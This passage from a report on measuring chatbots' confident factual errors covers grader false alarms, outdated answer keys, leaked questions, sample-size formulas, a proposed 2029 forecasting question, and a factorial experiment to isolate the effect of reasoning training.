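Their margin of error allows for chance in both the main test and the labelled sample. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers give an interval ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to tell 2% from 1%. Estimating $f$ to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 good answers checked by hand.

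Having people check every answer that the grader flags takes less work. In a test of 2,300 questions with a visible error rate of 3.8%, they would read fewer than 90 answers. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the errors that the grader misses. If the grader misses the same share of errors in both years, the ratio between the two years' error rates is still right. But if newer models make subtler errors and the share it catches, $s$, drops from 90% to 60%, the measured error rate will fall by a third even if the true rate hasn't changed. A tester can look for such a drop by planting known falsehoods in some answers and counting how many the grader catches.

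False alarms are common in practice. Two of Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand and compared their labels with those of VeriScore, the program that Chen and colleagues had also used. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the apparent errors were not errors. The source of evidence mattered even more. When the researchers checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, a larger change than any of the training methods produced in models that answered at length.

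A wrong answer key has the same effect as a false alarm. The SimpleQA paper estimated that about 3% of its questions were faulty, but when Haas and colleagues compared sources for 1,218 of them, they dropped 145 (12%) as ambiguous or conflicting. Their figure is probably higher partly because they had favoured questions that several models missed, and a wrong key makes a question look hard. They also found the original grader too strict with numbers. For example, it marked 8,333 UN volunteers wrong because the key was 8,282.

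Checking every answer key by hand is slow. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a faster way to clean up fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models review each item, and people inspect only the items that look suspect based on the models' verdicts.

Some answer keys were right when written but are now out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the keys' answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the benchmark. One key still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India lost the point. The program the researchers used to find current answers was right only about 90% of the time. Outdated keys hide progress, because more up-to-date models lose more points. GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the key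 marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, compared with 9% to 15% for the older Llama 2.

Leaked questions exaggerate progress instead, because a model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by remembering them. Artificial Analysis checks for this by comparing scores on the published and unpublished parts of AA-Omniscience. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored on average only 0.2 points lower on the public part. This suggests the two parts are about equally hard, but developers had had little time to train on the new public questions, so the same comparison in a year or two will be a better check for leaks. Even unpublished questions reach a company's servers whenever somebody tests its model, so it is safest to use new questions that no model has seen.

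### How many questions

Suppose one model makes confident errors on 2% of questions and another on 1%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), and at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference if there is none. If each model answers its own random sample, the number of questions per model is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

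The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With $p_1$ at 0.02 and $p_2$ at 0.01, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 questions. The tester would expect about 46 errors from one model and 23 from the other. As models improve, detecting another halving of the error rate takes more questions. Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200, while telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500.

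The questions must also be independent. SimpleQA contains 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and a model that is weak on one is probably weak on the rest. Claims in the same response also tend to be wrong together. If each response has ten claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, a tester needs 2.8 times as many claims, or about 6,500 instead of 2,300.

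Detecting a difference takes fewer questions than measuring its size. If one model makes 46 errors and another makes 23, the best estimate is a halving, but the data would also fit a fall of 20% or of nearly 70%. With 10,000 questions per model and error rates of 4% and 2%, the range narrows to between about 41% and 58%. Testing a forecast that depends on whether errors have halved takes a sample of roughly that size.

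### A forecasting question for the end of 2029

These choices can be combined in one question: on real factual questions, will leading chatbots make confident errors at most half as often in late 2029 as in early 2027? A complete resolution rule could read:

1. *Questions.* By March 2027, an organisation independent of AI developers draws 20,000 factual questions at random from conversations that users of several chatbots have agreed to share. It removes near-duplicates and questions whose answers could change before 2030, without looking at how any model performs. It then splits the questions at random into two halves and seals the second.
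2. *Chatbots.* By June 2027, it puts the first half to the free versions of the three most-used chatbots, with their default reasoning and search settings, and stores the answers. Between October and December 2029, it puts the second half to the free versions of the three most-used chatbots at that time.
3. *Grading.* After the second round, a model grades all the stored answers in random order, without their dates. Two people check every answer it flags, and a third settles disagreements. A response counts as a confident error if it contains at least one false statement that could mislead the user and gives no sign of doubt about that statement.
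4. *Usefulness.* The share of questions that receive a correct and direct answer without hedging must not fall by more than two percentage points.
5. *Resolution.* The question resolves Yes if the average error rate of the three chatbots in 2029 is at most half the 2027 average and the usefulness condition holds. Otherwise it resolves No. If the organisation has not published both rounds by June 2030, the question is void.

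No chatbot sees the same question in both years, so leaks can't affect the result. This requires a larger sample, because asking the same questions twice would cancel out some of the random variation in question difficulty. Grading both years together prevents a change of grader from being mistaken for a change in the models, as may have happened with OpenAI's figures between August and December 2025. Forecasters also know in advance from the rule how to treat hedges, refusals and search, which traders on Manifold argued over.

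A Yes would support people who expect a substantial fall. A fall of less than a quarter, or a larger one that fails the usefulness condition, would support those who doubt it. Anything in between would also resolve No, but would be weak evidence for either side. The same test, with a tenth in place of a half, would suit forecasters who expect errors to nearly vanish.

Full Fact plans more assessments over the next year. Its daily test is too small to measure an error rate, but it shows that an organization outside the industry can run such tests.

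### Separating reasoning from other causes

Even a clear drop in confident errors wouldn't show that better reasoning caused it. The best test is a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the possible causes. Researchers would start with one base model and train four versions of it: with and without reasoning training, and with and without a reward for abstaining when unsure. They would then test each version at three levels of reasoning effort (none, low and high), with and without search. The versions without reasoning training can still be tested at low and high effort because they can write out steps when told to. This design gives 24 combinations, or cells, from four training runs.

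Here is how the arithmetic might work for four of the cells, with invented error rates:

| | No reward for abstaining | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 10% | 6% |
| Reasoning training | 9% | 4% |

Reasoning training and giving the model a reason to abstain together cut errors from 10% to 4%. Without the reasoning training, the error rate would be 6%, two points higher. But adding reasoning training alone lowers the error rate by only one point. The other point requires both changes, so an experiment that varied one factor at a time would miss it. Detecting a one-point interaction when error rates are between 1% and 2% takes about 4,600 questions per condition, twice as many as a simple comparison.

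Published studies have filled parts of this design, mostly with different models and questions:

| Study | Reasoning training | Reward for abstaining | Reasoning effort | Search or documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Varied between released models | Not varied | Thinking on and off for one model | Not varied |
| Shi and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Not varied | Not varied |
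| Wei and colleagues (TruthRL) | Not isolated | Varied | Not varied | Varied |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not varied | Not varied | Varied | Varied for one model |
| Fan and colleagues | Not varied | Not varied | Varied | Varied for two models |
| Amatya and colleagues | Varied together with the reward | Varied together with the training | Not varied | Not varied |

Shi and colleagues came closest for the two kinds of training, filling three of the four cells in the example. But they measured refusals only on unanswerable questions, so their results don't give an ordinary error rate.

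The fourth cell, a reward for abstaining without reasoning training, is the hardest to fill. FAITH comes close, since it rewards appropriate refusals and pushes the model towards one-word answers. In Amatya and colleagues' rerun, however, the model never declined a SimpleQA question and got 95% of them wrong. This is stronger evidence that the method is hard to reproduce than of what a working reward for abstaining would do. None of the five methods fully matched its published results, so the experiments in the filled cells also need repeating.

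Running the tests would be cheap. Kalai and colleagues spent about $2,800 on their SimpleQA experiment with four frontier models. The main expense is training, which outsiders can afford only for fairly small models. TruthRL's benefit shrank as models grew, so results from small models may not apply to larger ones. Only the leading developers could run the full experiment on a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra.

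If more than half of the fall in errors disappeared without reasoning training, reasoning could fairly be called the main cause. If less than a quarter disappeared, and the result held at every level of effort, the fall would be mostly due to other causes. A test with search switched off should come first, because search could make every version nearly perfect on short questions and hide the difference between them.

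### Whether developers have changed their scoring

Developers would produce some of the necessary data without a special project if they scored their models differently. They could use the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose, which can also be set by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. With a target of 75%, for example, developers could tell the model that it will get three-quarters of a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

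Stating the rule makes a large difference. When the instructions described the scoring behind a net score, all four models did better:

| Model | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |

These gains required no new training, so a tester who changes the instructions between two years' tests could mistake the effect of the new wording for progress.

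The proposal has been only partly adopted. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a source for the net score, and OpenAI's GPT-5 card listed errors alongside accuracy. But the proposal also calls for telling the model the penalty, and a developer can report a penalised score without doing so. AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

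The Intelligence Index now includes AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives twice as much weight, 10%, to HLE-Diamond, a revised set of expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On HLE-Diamond, the model is instructed to state how confident it is, but the score counts only right answers, so guessing can never lower it.

Stated targets are also limited because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. A model that abstains well under explicit rules may still guess in an ordinary conversation.
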